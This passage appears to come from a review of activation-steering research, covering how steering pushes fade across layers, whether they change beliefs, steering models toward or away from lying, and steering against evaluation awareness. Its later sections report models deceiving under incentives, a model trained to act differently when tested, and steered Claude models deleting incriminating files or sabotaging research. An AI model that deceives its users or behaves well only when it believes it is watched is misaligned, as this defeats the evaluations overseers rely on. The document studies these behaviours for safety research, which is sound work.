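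Steering can also improve a model's first decision but leave it worse at finishing the task. Cai and colleagues tested whether models could choose correctly between calling a tool, asking for missing information and declining. On Qwen3's first decision, one steering method slightly beat prompting, by 42.0 to 40.5 per cent. After the user supplied whatever was missing, however, the steered model completed only 16.3 per cent of the cases correctly, against 24.5 per cent with prompting. Steering was more helpful when the aim was better mathematics. The best vector for each model raised accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points on problems like those used to build it, though results on harder competitions were uneven.

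The reasoning-length results cover only one strength for each method, so a gentler push might have kept more of Llama's accuracy. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) found across 50 behaviours that a trait first strengthens and then weakens as the push grows, which leaves a limited range of useful strengths. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) examined how much of this range remains under a fixed limit on damage. Raj steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters along mean differences for seven behaviours, such as refusal and flattery. For each one, Raj chose the most effective strength at which even a pessimistic estimate of the loss on three general tests stayed within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points, then checked that same strength on new questions.

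The effects on behaviour carried over very well (rank correlation 0.945), but the pushes stayed within the limit less reliably. Only 37.5 per cent of the chosen pushes passed both checks at a limit of 1 point, compared with 72.7 per cent at 3 points and 76.8 per cent at 5. Some failures at the strictest limit may be due to sampling noise. On a test with 1,500 questions, if a push changes 8 per cent of the answers, half for the better and half for the worse, it does no harm on average, but the pessimistic estimate of its loss would still exceed 1 point. More seriously, Raj found damage to abilities outside the three tests, even from pushes that had stayed within the limit. A clinic therefore cannot rely on a test of a steered model's general knowledge to detect damage to its arithmetic.

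### How a push fades between layers

Because layers only add to the residual stream, a push $v$ stays in the running sum, and the total change further on is

$$\Delta x = v + \sum_{\ell} \big[f_\ell(x_\ell + \Delta x_\ell) - f_\ell(x_\ell)\big],$$

where $x_\ell$ is the unsteered activation that enters layer $\ell$, $\Delta x_\ell$ is the change that has reached it, and $f_\ell$ is what the layer adds. The push disappears completely only if later layers add its exact opposite. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair.

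A push can also lose its effect without any repair. If the residual stream grows from length 10 to length 100 over the remaining layers, a push of length 5 goes from half the stream's length to a twentieth of it. Each layer rescales its input, so later layers receive the push at this smaller relative size. These layers may also represent the concept along a different direction, in which case a probe fitted there won't detect the push even though it is still present.

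In *Stories in Space*, a push along a probe's weights for happiness at layer 8 faded after a few layers, while a push at every layer from 7 to 14 lasted to the output. The paper attributes the fading to self-repair, but it read each layer with that layer's own probe, so the same pattern could appear if the concept's direction changed from layer to layer. Pushing at eight layers also adds much more in total than pushing at one, so the natural comparison would be a single push of the same total size.

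The fading also depended on the direction of the push. *Stories in Space* found that pushing at a single layer worked with a mean difference but not with the probe's weights. This suggests that later layers don't cancel every disturbance, and it fits the earlier finding that probe weights tend to influence the output less than mean differences of the same length.

Basu and colleagues suggest that a push at one layer may also do nothing because of redundancy. Several layers might each detect from the words "swollen" and "antibiotic" that a patient is in danger, so changing the result at one layer would leave the others intact. Pushing at more layers should help in that case, though a push that lasts to the output can still be the wrong correction. It did not help with Liu's medical questions, where steering three layers changed accuracy by 0.2 points and steering five lowered it by 1.6.

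In other experiments, pushes lasted. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) describes a push at layer 16 that still had a smooth, orderly effect on activations at layers 20 to 31. The effect did not carry over reliably to the next token, so steering had to continue throughout the answer. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a more direct test of what later layers do with a push. The experimenters added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one. If the layers in between had turned the push into a lasting state of their own, the subtraction would have come too late to undo its effect. The experimenters found no evidence that the layers do this quickly, which suggests that the vector itself has to remain in the residual stream for many layers.

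### Returning to the question mid-answer

Sometimes a model's answer recovers while the push is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects and boosted an unrelated SAE feature at every token. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B to explain how to calculate a probability while they boosted a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and then explained probability, though it also mentioned an unrelated law from optics.

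A judge model split each response at every explicit restart and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. With steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of 4,877 responses and improved in 3.8 per cent. The four smaller models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved in less than 1 per cent. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

The large model doesn't need to detect interference in its own activations to restart its answer, because off-topic text alone can trigger a restart. McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic text and had the same model continue them without steering. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5 per cent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 per cent in the matching steered runs. About 95 per cent of the unsteered restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered ones, so steering makes recovery harder.

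McKenzie and colleagues then used 447 recovered responses to test why the text stays on topic after a restart. Steered text scored 8.7 for relevance with nothing before it, 30.4 after a clean, on-topic passage of matching length, and 54.5 after the model's own restart. Having recent on-topic text to continue thus explains about half of the improvement. The researchers leave open whether the rest comes from the particular wording of the correction or from some internal process. Part of it may be a selection effect, because they chose the 447 responses for having recovered, whereas the text after a clean passage was a fresh attempt that could fail.

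There is some evidence that internal features contribute to recovery. Setting 26 SAE features to zero cut successful recoveries from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, while zeroing random features of similar activity did not reduce them. The 26 features are mixed, and their labels don't suggest a clear mechanism for noticing errors. Prompting Llama to get back on track if it went off topic had a much larger effect, raising successful recoveries to 14.8 per cent.

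A rate of 3.8 per cent is a small obstacle to correcting a model by steering it. These pushes were also meant to be irrelevant to the question, whereas a helpful push may produce no strange text for the model to react to. However, the count leaves out silent recoveries, in which an answer drifts back to the subject with no stated correction.

### Are larger models harder to steer?

McKenzie and colleagues caution that their five models differ in architecture and training as well as size. They also steered the largest model 41 per cent of the way through its layers, compared with 59 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B, so the largest model had far more layers left in which to recover.

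*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, describes a small experiment on Gemma 3 models of several sizes. The models were asked what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon), and the steering vector was the activation at "owl" minus the activation at "hawk" in a sentence about the bird. In small models, some steering strengths produced the answer "owl" while the model could still solve simple programming problems. The largest models became incoherent before they gave the false answer. With two further questions, about a capital city and a planet, the range of useful strengths also narrowed across the three smallest models.

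The evidence is limited to three questions, five programming problems and one simple kind of vector. The author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, but acknowledges that a lack of skill at steering may also explain the result. A commenter who used a different method based on the structure of the model's weights saw no clear limit in Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters.

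A somewhat larger test found a similar trend for refusal. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, added a mean difference at one layer at a time in models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and measured the change in the model's choice between refusing and complying. They summarise the largest effect $y$ as a function of size $x$, in billions of parameters:

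$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}.$$

This gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. A curve with three adjustable numbers can pass through almost any three points, so the good fit is little evidence of how other sizes would behave. Nearly all of the decline comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters. Ali and colleagues suggest that larger models "drown out" the vector with more computation, but the 70-billion-parameter model has twice as many layers as the 13-billion one and was almost as easy to steer.

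Other results, however, show that large models can be steered. Beaglehole and colleagues found newer and larger models more steerable across their 512 concepts, Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the best result for flipping wrong signs in arithmetic came from Llama 3.3 70B. It may instead become harder with size to overturn an answer that the model gives with great confidence, such as a well-known fact. Competition between tokens alone would explain this, since an unlikely answer needs a much larger rise in its score to overtake a near-certain one. Comparing small and large models on questions that they answer with equal confidence could separate the effect of size from that of confidence.

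## When a push changes behaviour, has it changed the belief that was read?

A push that changes a model's answer may not have corrected the belief that a probe read, because it can change what the model says without changing the information the model uses in later computation. In Billa's demonstration, a push made Gemma place Big Ben in "the heart of Paris". A follow-up question about which river flows past Big Ben could test what the push changed. Gemma should name the Seine if the push changed where it locates Big Ben, but the Thames if the push only made the word "Paris" more likely.

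Even this test is flawed, because once Gemma has written "Paris", it can name the Seine just from reading that word in its own text. A better test changes the internal state but not the visible text, then prompts the model for something that follows from the new state.

Whether a push changed the belief or only the behaviour matters more when a model has to act on the answer over many steps, because the model may go back to the old belief in later steps. It may not matter to someone who needs a single right answer.

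### A state with a hidden part

Benjamin Shih, John Winnicki and Eric Darve built such a test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to track a walk among eight states. Each state consists of one of four visible positions and a hidden bit. A tally of the moves gives the position, but the hidden bit also depends on their order, because each move keeps or flips the bit depending on the position. After every move, the model writes down the position and the bit.

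The researchers then edited the activation at the token where the model had written the bit, using mean differences between states with opposite bits, and left the written token unchanged. If the written bit is 1 and the edit makes the activation look like 0, a model that computes from the edited value should write 0 when the next move keeps the bit and 1 when it flips the bit. A push that only favoured one answer would produce the expected result for just one of these moves.

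The model followed the edited value in 80 per cent of cases under one set of rules and 91 per cent under another, compared with about 2 per cent for similar edits in random directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the answer usually changed to match. A Mistral model gave similar results. These results are strong evidence that the edit changed the state the model was computing from.

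However, the result depended on how the model was trained. The bit is a word in the text, so a probe could read it perfectly in the original Qwen model and in a version trained only on final answers, but the same edit gave no control over the next bit in either model. Of the three models in which the bit was readable, only one used it in this way.

### Steering outside the natural range

Shih and colleagues also steered the trained model with function vectors, which induce a task. The vectors produced the intended next bit in 64 per cent of new cases under the first set of rules, not far below the 80 per cent for the direct edit. But the two changes had quite different directions, with a typical cosine of 0.25. A push that always produced the same bit would be right for about half of the moves, so 64 per cent is fairly weak evidence that the function vector changed the state.

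They then tested whether steering recreates the state a model reaches on its own. They gave Llama 3.1 8B ten English words with their Spanish translations shuffled, so that the examples no longer showed how to translate. As a reference, they overwrote the last token's activation at every remaining layer with the activation from a correctly paired prompt. Adding a function vector at one layer produced 82 per cent of the reference effect. In Qwen 2.5 7B, on a task that put verbs into the past tense, it produced 54 per cent.

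However, the vectors were 26 and 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between the two prompts. When scaled to the natural length, they had less than 2 per cent of the reference effect. Copying in the natural activation at that one layer did no better. The steering therefore worked without recreating the model's natural state at that point, though this state may be spread over several tokens or layers.

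In a further test that bears more directly on correction, the researchers assigned the right answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. A push towards "the correct answer" should then have favoured the other label, but it did not. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) finds that the most effective vectors come from activations just before a model produces a behaviour, and that the behaviour's mere appearance in the text does not explain their success. Such vectors may reflect what the model is about to write more than what it takes to be true.

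Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found a similar problem with an SAE feature in Gemma 2 2B that responds to unfamiliar names. Earlier work had used pushes about twice as long as the residual stream to make Gemma decline questions. Che and Li instead copied the feature's value from a question about an unknown film, say, into a matching question about a known one. They measured the result as a share of the natural difference:

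$$\rho_{\text{install}} = \frac{\text{abstention after copying} - \text{abstention before}}{\text{abstention on unknown} - \text{abstention on known}}.$$

Suppose Gemma abstained on 10 per cent of known cases and 90 per cent of unknown ones, and copying raised the rate on known cases to 14 per cent. Copying would then have transferred 4 of the 80 percentage points between them, or 5 per cent of the difference. In the experiment, copying also transferred only a small fraction of the difference. The feature tracks unfamiliarity, and a large enough push along it forces abstention, but at its natural values it accounts for little of Gemma's abstention.

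### Different vectors, the same behaviour

Behaviour also cannot identify which vector produced it. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, show this with the Jacobian $J$, the table of slopes. If some direction $v_0$ has no effect on the token scores, so that $Jv_0 = 0$, then

$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv.$$

Suppose the output depends only on the first two of three coordinates. The pushes (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 5) then have the same effect on the output, so no test of the output can show which of them matches the model's own representation.

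Few directions in a real model are likely to have exactly no effect, but many have very little. Shafran and Geva found that the sensitive directions vary with the context, so two vectors that look equivalent on some prompts may differ on others.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than the algebra. They added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for traits such as politeness, and the resulting text got similar classifier scores. But the added vectors did change the token scores. For truthfulness in Qwen 2.5 3B, they shifted the token scores slightly more than the steering vector did. In Llama, two sentiment vectors with a cosine of −0.54 gave similar classifier scores, but this could also happen if neither vector changed the sentiment much.

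In Qwen, a function vector built for a different task worked at least as well on verb tenses as the one built for them. Raj found that mean differences clearly outperformed random vectors of the same length, but notes that this does not make them unique representations of the behaviour.

### Adding and removing

Adding a direction tests whether it can produce a behaviour (sufficiency), and removing it tests whether the behaviour depends on it (necessity). In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), adding a direction linked to derailed answers produced such answers. Removing it from all 80 layers cut their number from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in another. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most answers but preserved the behaviour. The behaviour therefore seems to depend largely, but not entirely, on the linked direction.

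In 2026, an independent researcher published a forum post testing safety probes for refusal and sycophancy in four families of models. Pushing along the probes' directions changed behaviour steadily, but removing those directions often didn't. In Gemma 2, removing the mean difference for refusal raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points. When the researcher recalculated the direction without the largest source of variation within the classes, removing it lowered the rate by 17 points. One explanation is that the original direction mostly reflected some other property of the prompts, such as formality or length. For sycophancy in Llama 3, removing the mean difference worked, but removing the probe's direction had no clear effect. *Centered Ablation* (2026) also found that the direction that best separated the classes was the least effective one to remove.

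A failed removal does not prove that the model ignores a direction. The two tests can disagree when several components produce a behaviour together:

| How two components combine | Adding one | Removing one |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | The behaviour appears | The behaviour remains |
| Both are necessary | Nothing happens | The behaviour disappears |

*Many Are My Names* (2026) describes the first case. Removing a single SAE feature rarely changed a behaviour known to be tied to it, partly because the model can recover the same information from other tokens. Che and Li found opposite patterns in two models when they used mean differences between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the value in had a strong effect and removing it had a weak one, which fits the first row. Gemma 2 2B showed the reverse, which fits the second row.

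### Features that the search itself creates

Copying values between runs can also make a model seem to use a feature that it doesn't use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a tiny network that turns an input $x$ into the three numbers $(x, 0, x)$. The network outputs twice the second number plus the third, so its output is $x$. The first number tracks the input but has no effect on the output, while the second could affect the output but is always zero.

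Suppose the network is processing the input 2, so its internal numbers are (2, 0, 2). A researcher copies in the value from a run with the input 6, but only along the direction (1, 1, 0), which mixes the first two numbers equally. The result is (4, 2, 2), and the output is 2 × 2 + 2 = 6. The third number, which normally determines the output by itself, has not changed, yet the researcher could wrongly conclude from the new output that this direction is where the network stores its input.

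Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, where the model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Copying a middle layer's activation along just one direction removed 47 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name, while copying the whole activation slightly strengthened that preference. This would be very odd if the layer normally carried the relevant information.

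*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to directions that may each have a genuine use. A parasite feature combines a direction that only distinguishes inputs with an unrelated direction that changes outputs. The researchers searched Pythia 1B for a feature that makes a verb plural when its subject is a woman, which is not a rule of English. Their search method found one by combining a direction for gender with another that controls whether verbs are singular or plural.

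A second example is more worrying because the feature seems plausible. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one and get 91. If a model stores the carry as a separate feature, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. The search found a two-dimensional part of Llama 3.1 8B's activations where such copying worked well. One direction in it separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while the direction at right angles changed the answer by 10. Removing both directions only reduced addition accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Other components may have compensated, but the simplest explanation is that Llama did not need this feature to add.

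Researchers disagree about how to interpret such cases. In response to the 2023 work, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued that a genuine feature can also overlap with directions that have no effect on the output. Sutter and colleagues answer that joining two causally unrelated directions is unfaithful to the model in any case. They needed a more flexible search than the usual one to find their clearest examples.

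Selective steering, such as the gated tool-call method of Wang and colleagues, deliberately makes a similar link between the probe and the push. It can work as a correction, but because the link is in the researchers' code, its success is not evidence that the model itself uses what the probe reads.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had already raised the same problem for editing weights. It studied causal tracing, a method for locating facts. For example, the method adds noise to the words "Space Needle" so that the model no longer answers "Seattle", then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. The layers where restoration brings the answer back are supposed to carry the fact. Researchers had used this method to decide which layer's weights to edit.

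Hase and colleagues compared tracing results with editing success for 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation was −0.13. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

The edits succeeded so often, with an average score of 99 per cent at layer 6, that there was little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for other measures, such as whether an edit carried over to a rephrased question. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information the model gathers at other layers. Makelov and colleagues propose, more specifically, that an edit can activate a normally dormant pathway whether or not the fact is stored there.

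### Evidence of a corrected belief

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) propose three tests of a changed belief: whether the model applies it in related tasks, whether it survives challenge, and whether the model represents it like other things it takes to be true. They implanted false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model that believed this should use the higher figure when it writes code for a smart oven, even if nobody mentions the fact.

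| Method | Used in related tasks | Survives challenge |
|---|---|---|
| A persuasive system prompt | Usually | Often not |
| Direct edits to weights | Rarely | Rarely |
| Training on many documents that assume the fact | Usually | Usually, unless the fact is blatantly false |

Slocum and colleagues did not test activation steering, but one could apply similar checks to it. Suppose a push makes a model recognise that the patient with swollen lips needs urgent help. If it corrected the model's belief, several other things should be true:

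- The model says no when asked whether she can wait until tomorrow, and yes when asked whether she needs help now. A push that only favours "yes" would fail one of these.
- It advises against taking tonight's dose of the antibiotic, although the question doesn't mention an allergy.
- It keeps to its assessment if the user insists that the reaction is mild.
- A push about as large as the natural difference between emergencies and other messages is enough.
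- It still reassures patients whose symptoms are harmless.

Steering studies often grade only the model's immediate answer, which does not show whether the push changed the model's belief or only its wording. For example, a push might stop a model from mentioning that it is being tested even though the model still recognises the test.

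## Can lying, or behaving well only for a test, be corrected from inside?

Lies should be among the easier errors to correct by steering, because a model that lies already has the right answer available. In practice, attempts to steer models out of lying have ranged from complete failure to near-complete success.

### Readable lies and a failed push

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports the complete failure. Nyoma asked 24 simple factual questions of three small chat models from different developers: Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Phi-3-mini and SmolLM2 1.7B. Each model answered once plainly and once in a game of make-believe that called for a false answer.

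Activation vectors differ in length and layout between models, so Nyoma described each activation by a list of 48 numbers, its cosines with the activations for 48 neutral reference prompts. Probes fitted on these lists in one model distinguished lies from honest answers in another with an average AUROC of 0.933.

It is less clear that the probes detected lying. The honest prompts were short direct questions, while every lie followed the same game instructions, so a probe that recognised only the game would score just as well. Truth probes fitted only on honest conversations have the same problem, because two labels always coincide in that data. When Nyoma tested the probes on a bluffing game with different wording, in a different model, their average score fell to 0.821, still well above chance.

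Nyoma also padded the honest prompts with filler until they were as long as the lying ones. Probes still transferred between Qwen and SmolLM2, with AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.90, but the AUROC for transfer from Qwen to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to near zero, far worse than guessing. Phi-3 may respond unusually to filler, as Nyoma suspects, but a lie detector should not depend so heavily on filler in the honest prompts.

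*Rift* also proposes a sign of lying that needs no labels. It uses the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the activations for all the tokens in a text, which measure how strongly the activations extend along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The residual rank is the share that remains after the eight largest:

$$\text{residual rank} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_1 + \dots + \sigma_8}{\sum_i \sigma_i}.$$

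Nyoma trained a small GPT-2 model to answer correctly in general but falsely after a trigger word, and trained a second one only on the false answers. The first model scored 0.165 when it lied and the second scored 0.077, although both learned the same false answers. Nyoma's explanation is that only the first model had also learned the correct answers, which conflict with the false ones.

Prompt length is a simpler explanation. A text of eight tokens or fewer has at most eight singular values, so it always scores zero, and more tokens can raise the score. Only the lying prompts contained the trigger word, and the same model scored 0.076 without it. Nyoma controlled for length in Qwen by using a repeated filler word, and the difference persisted, but repeating a word adds tokens without adding much variety.

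For the steering test, Nyoma computed the mean difference between lying and honest activations in Qwen 1.5B and tried this vector on eight facts. Adding it produced odd fragments, such as "Snowfall" for Everest, and no plausible false answers. This at first looked like a perfect switch to lying because all eight answers lacked the correct word. Subtracting the vector while the model lied did not restore the truth in any of the eight cases. Nyoma concludes that lies in these models are readable but not "writable".

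Eight cases are far too few for that conclusion. Zero successes in eight tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 37 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. *Rift* reports that steering in GPT-2 raised the number of correct answers after the trigger from 7.7 to 10.0 out of 20, averaged over three runs, a net correction of about 19 per cent of the wrong answers. At that rate, eight tries would all fail nearly one time in five.

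The test also didn't use the probe that scored 0.933. That probe measures cosine similarity to reference prompts, whereas the push used the mean difference between prompts that set up a fiction game and prompts that asked a plain question. That vector probably represents fiction at least as much as lying, which would explain "Snowfall". It resembles the vector for invented countries, which seems to have moved Gemma towards a situation rather than a different response.

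### Lies with a motive

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, had much more success with a much larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. Each system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and the user then asked about that fact. Some prompts instructed the model to deceive the user, either by fabricating an answer or by omitting the fact. Others only gave it an incentive to deceive, and Luikham calls the resulting deception spontaneous.

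Luikham took mean differences between deceptive and honest cases at the last token of the prompt and subtracted them at 14 layers. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (honest) to 100 (deceptive):

| Prompts | No steering | Vector from instructed deception | Vector from spontaneous deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive, fabrication | 6.2 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| Incentive, omission | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 |
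| Instruction to fabricate | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |
| Instruction to omit | 80.2 | 14.3 | 40.2 |

Both vectors reduced deception in every row. The vector from instructed deception also reduced spontaneous deception, which matters because developers worry most about deployed models that deceive without being told to.

Llama rarely fabricated without being instructed to, so Luikham looked separately at the scenarios where it did. There were 29 of these, judging by the reported percentages. The vector from instructed deception brought the fabrication score below 50 in 28 of them, the vector from spontaneous deception in 25, and random directions in about 10 on average. About a third of these fabrications therefore disappeared under steering unrelated to deception, but the two deception vectors clearly had a larger effect.

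These figures may overstate how often the model became honest, because an answer can also get a low fabrication score by leaving the fact out. When Luikham graded 120 answers by hand, the judge agreed on fabrication in 85 per cent of them and on omission in 82 per cent. Honesty was also easy in one respect, because the true answer was in the system prompt and the model only had to repeat it.

The most effective steering vectors came from the last token of the prompt, even though deception was much easier to detect in the answer. A probe detected spontaneous deception with an AUROC of 0.981 on the answer tokens but only 0.604 at the last prompt token. The position of these vectors fits the earlier evidence that effective vectors come from activations just before a behaviour begins.

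### Easier to push towards deception

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Lies* that steering worked mainly in the unwanted direction, toward deception. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 12 deceptive and 13 honest roles and used the mean difference between the two groups as the steering vector. They tested the model on 27 scenarios in which the system prompt contained an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. An AI assistant scored each answer 1 for disclosing the fact, 0.5 for disclosing part of it and 0 for hiding it, without knowing which answers came from steered runs.

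| Direction | Push towards honesty | No push | Push towards deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive minus honest roles | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Linear probe for lies | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.39 |
| Random direction | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Steering the model towards deception had a clear effect. Steering it the other way gave a gain of 0.13, but this is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.00 to 0.26. The steered answers also took on the manner of the deceptive roles, so the vector may have made the model play a dishonest character without affecting any decision to hide this particular fact.

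The role vector and the probe detected lies almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.971 on a separate set of Llama's own lies. But only steering with the role vector had a clear effect on disclosure, so the two directions' accuracy at detecting lies did not predict their difference in steering.

Al Zami and colleagues also built a vector for knowing an answer, using questions that Llama can answer and questions that nobody can. In a small test on questions about hazardous subjects, subtracting this vector made Llama deny knowing answers that it still gave in a separate check. At the strongest setting, it denied knowing the answer to 17 of 20 questions. Adding the vector had no usable effect and did not make Llama more forthcoming.

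### Do these results conflict?

Luikham's result contradicts the general claim that lies can be detected inside a model but not corrected there. It is compatible with the failure in Qwen 1.5B, because the two tests differ in almost every way. Nyoma's test required a small model to recall a fact and state it despite an instruction to say something else. Luikham's much larger model had the fact in its prompt, and the judge gave partial credit. Steering also worked when Luikham's prompts instructed the model to lie, so such an instruction can't fully explain the failure in Qwen 1.5B.

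The contrast between Luikham's results and those of Al Zami and colleagues is harder to explain, since both used Llama models with 70 billion parameters and scenarios with a motive to hide a fact. Luikham took vectors from the same kind of scenario and applied them at 14 layers, while Al Zami and colleagues took theirs from role-play about other subjects and applied them at one layer. Either difference could explain the contrast, and so could chance, since there were only 27 scenarios. Nobody seems to have varied the source of the vector and the number of layers separately.

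In both studies, honesty largely means disclosure, and disclosing more would not always be a correction. A model that repeats every relevant fact in its system prompt would be more honest about a faulty product, but it might also reveal a password or another customer's address. Neither study tested steering on prompts where the model had a good reason to keep something confidential.

### Steering what the model reports

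Two further studies steered what a model reports about its reasoning or its sources. A model's written reasoning is unfaithful if it hides what led to the answer. *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (2026) found directions for faithfulness in the middle and late layers. Steering along them recovered up to 46 per cent of the "monitorability" of the written reasoning, not of internal states, with side effects below 5 per cent.

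This result is promising, but it concerns a different problem from restoring a true answer. The model can become more open in its reasoning about why it chose a wrong answer without correcting that answer. A push could also make the model mention more possible influences, whether or not they affected the answer.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses "faithfulness" to mean accuracy to a document. A model may silently alter a document's claims when they conflict with its training, for example when a post contains false health advice. In Gemma 3 27B, a steering vector built from 82 pairs of opposing and confirming documents raised the share of faithful answers on 100 cases from 76 to 93 per cent. This net correction of 17 of the 24 errors is one of the best results for any kind of error. The benefit collapsed when the vector was applied at about twice its best strength. The correct content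 was in the prompt, as in Luikham's scenarios.

### A model that researchers taught to notice tests

Developers decide whether to release a model partly from how it behaves in tests. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make the results misleading if the model behaves better when it notices a test. Using steering to suppress this recognition may let evaluators see how the model behaves when it takes a situation to be real, but it does not improve the model.

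Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tested this with a model they had taught to write Python type hints when it was being tested but not in real use. Type hints are short notes in code that record, for example, whether a variable holds a number or text. They are harmless and easy to count.

1. Hua and colleagues continued the model's training on documents about the model itself. Some described it as using type hints in evaluations but not in deployment. Others described it as recognising a certain cue as a sure sign of a test.
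2. They then used expert iteration, in which a model produces many answers and researchers train it further on those that show the desired behaviour. Here the desired behaviour was writing type hints in evaluation settings. Afterwards, the model wrote them more often in evaluations than in deployment.
3. They built a steering vector from the original model, as it was before either kind of training.
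4. They added this vector to the trained model's activations during evaluations. The model then behaved as it does in deployment, even when the prompt contained the cue.

This is a strong experiment because the researchers can observe how the trained model behaves in deployment, so they know how it should behave when steered during a test. The steering vector came from the original model, which had not yet learned to connect tests with type hints, so it is unlikely to act on type hints directly. It more probably weakens the model's recognition that it is being tested, which later training had linked to type hints.

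However, the link is simple and artificial. A model that has learned from many kinds of training to behave better in tests may not have a single internal signal of being tested that controls all of its good behaviour. Steering that makes code sloppier could also remove type hints, so a full check would compare other features of the steered code with those of code the model writes in deployment.

Such vectors have had mixed results in other experiments. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) also describes a model trained to produce a marker in tests. A sentence in the system prompt denying that the scenario was an evaluation reduced the marker to almost zero on every dataset, and vectors reduced it less. A sentence describing the scenario as a deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because people can also test deployed models. This model apparently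 treated the denial as true, but a vector could work better on a model that treated it as evidence of a test.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports steering Llama 3.1 8B at three layers along a direction that separates evaluation from deployment. The steering changed behaviour on three separate tasks, and random vectors of the same size reproduced none of the effects. The direction therefore affects the model's behaviour. However, steering also modestly reduced accuracy on general tasks, making the steered model slightly less capable than the one people will use.

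### Suppressing test recognition in Claude

Anthropic has run similar experiments on its own models and reports them in system cards, the documents it publishes about a model's abilities and safety tests. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) gives the most detailed figures. The main test used 100 invented scenarios that gave the model an opportunity for misconduct, such as deleting evidence against itself. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took the opportunity, and in over 80 per cent of its answers it mentioned that it might be in a test.

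Anthropic steered against 14 vectors that might represent this recognition. Ten were SAE features, with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content" and "Living in a simulation or dream". Four were differences between paired sentences, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". The researchers tuned the steering strength to get the largest visible effects without making the text incoherent.

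| Test | Sonnet 4.5, no steering | Sonnet 4.5, steered against test recognition | Earlier Claude Sonnet 4, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented opportunities for misconduct | 0% misconduct | 0 to 9%, depending on the vector | About 11% |
| Sabotage of research | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 0% | 0% | Not stated |

All 14 vectors made the model mention tests less often in the main test, but most either raised misconduct to between 1 and 5 per cent or did not raise it at all. Ten random SAE features produced no misconduct in a total of about 1,000 answers, so the highest rates do not come from pushing the model in just any direction. An earlier snapshot from Sonnet 4.5's training was more sensitive, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often in the main test than Sonnet 4 did.

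In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 played an AI assistant that had been sharing its company's confidential techniques with students. Without steering, it refused to delete the incriminating files and did not mention a test. With one of the sentence-pair vectors suppressed, it went through its routine tasks and deleted the files. This suggests that unspoken recognition of a test had contributed to the refusal. But the steered model also didn't reason about the deletion, which is unusual even for misconduct in such scenarios. The steering may just have made it less careful.

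Anthropic also checked whether the features matter without steering. In the earlier snapshot, the activity of four of them predicted which answers would involve misconduct, even among answers that did not mention a test, but it explained only a small part of the variation.

The experiments on later models had broadly similar results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes experiments on an early version of that model with three vectors, which represented being in a test, being observed and behaving differently when observed. The control vectors came from irrelevant sentence pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. All three test-related vectors reduced explicit mentions of tests and moderately increased misaligned behaviour in simulated conversations.

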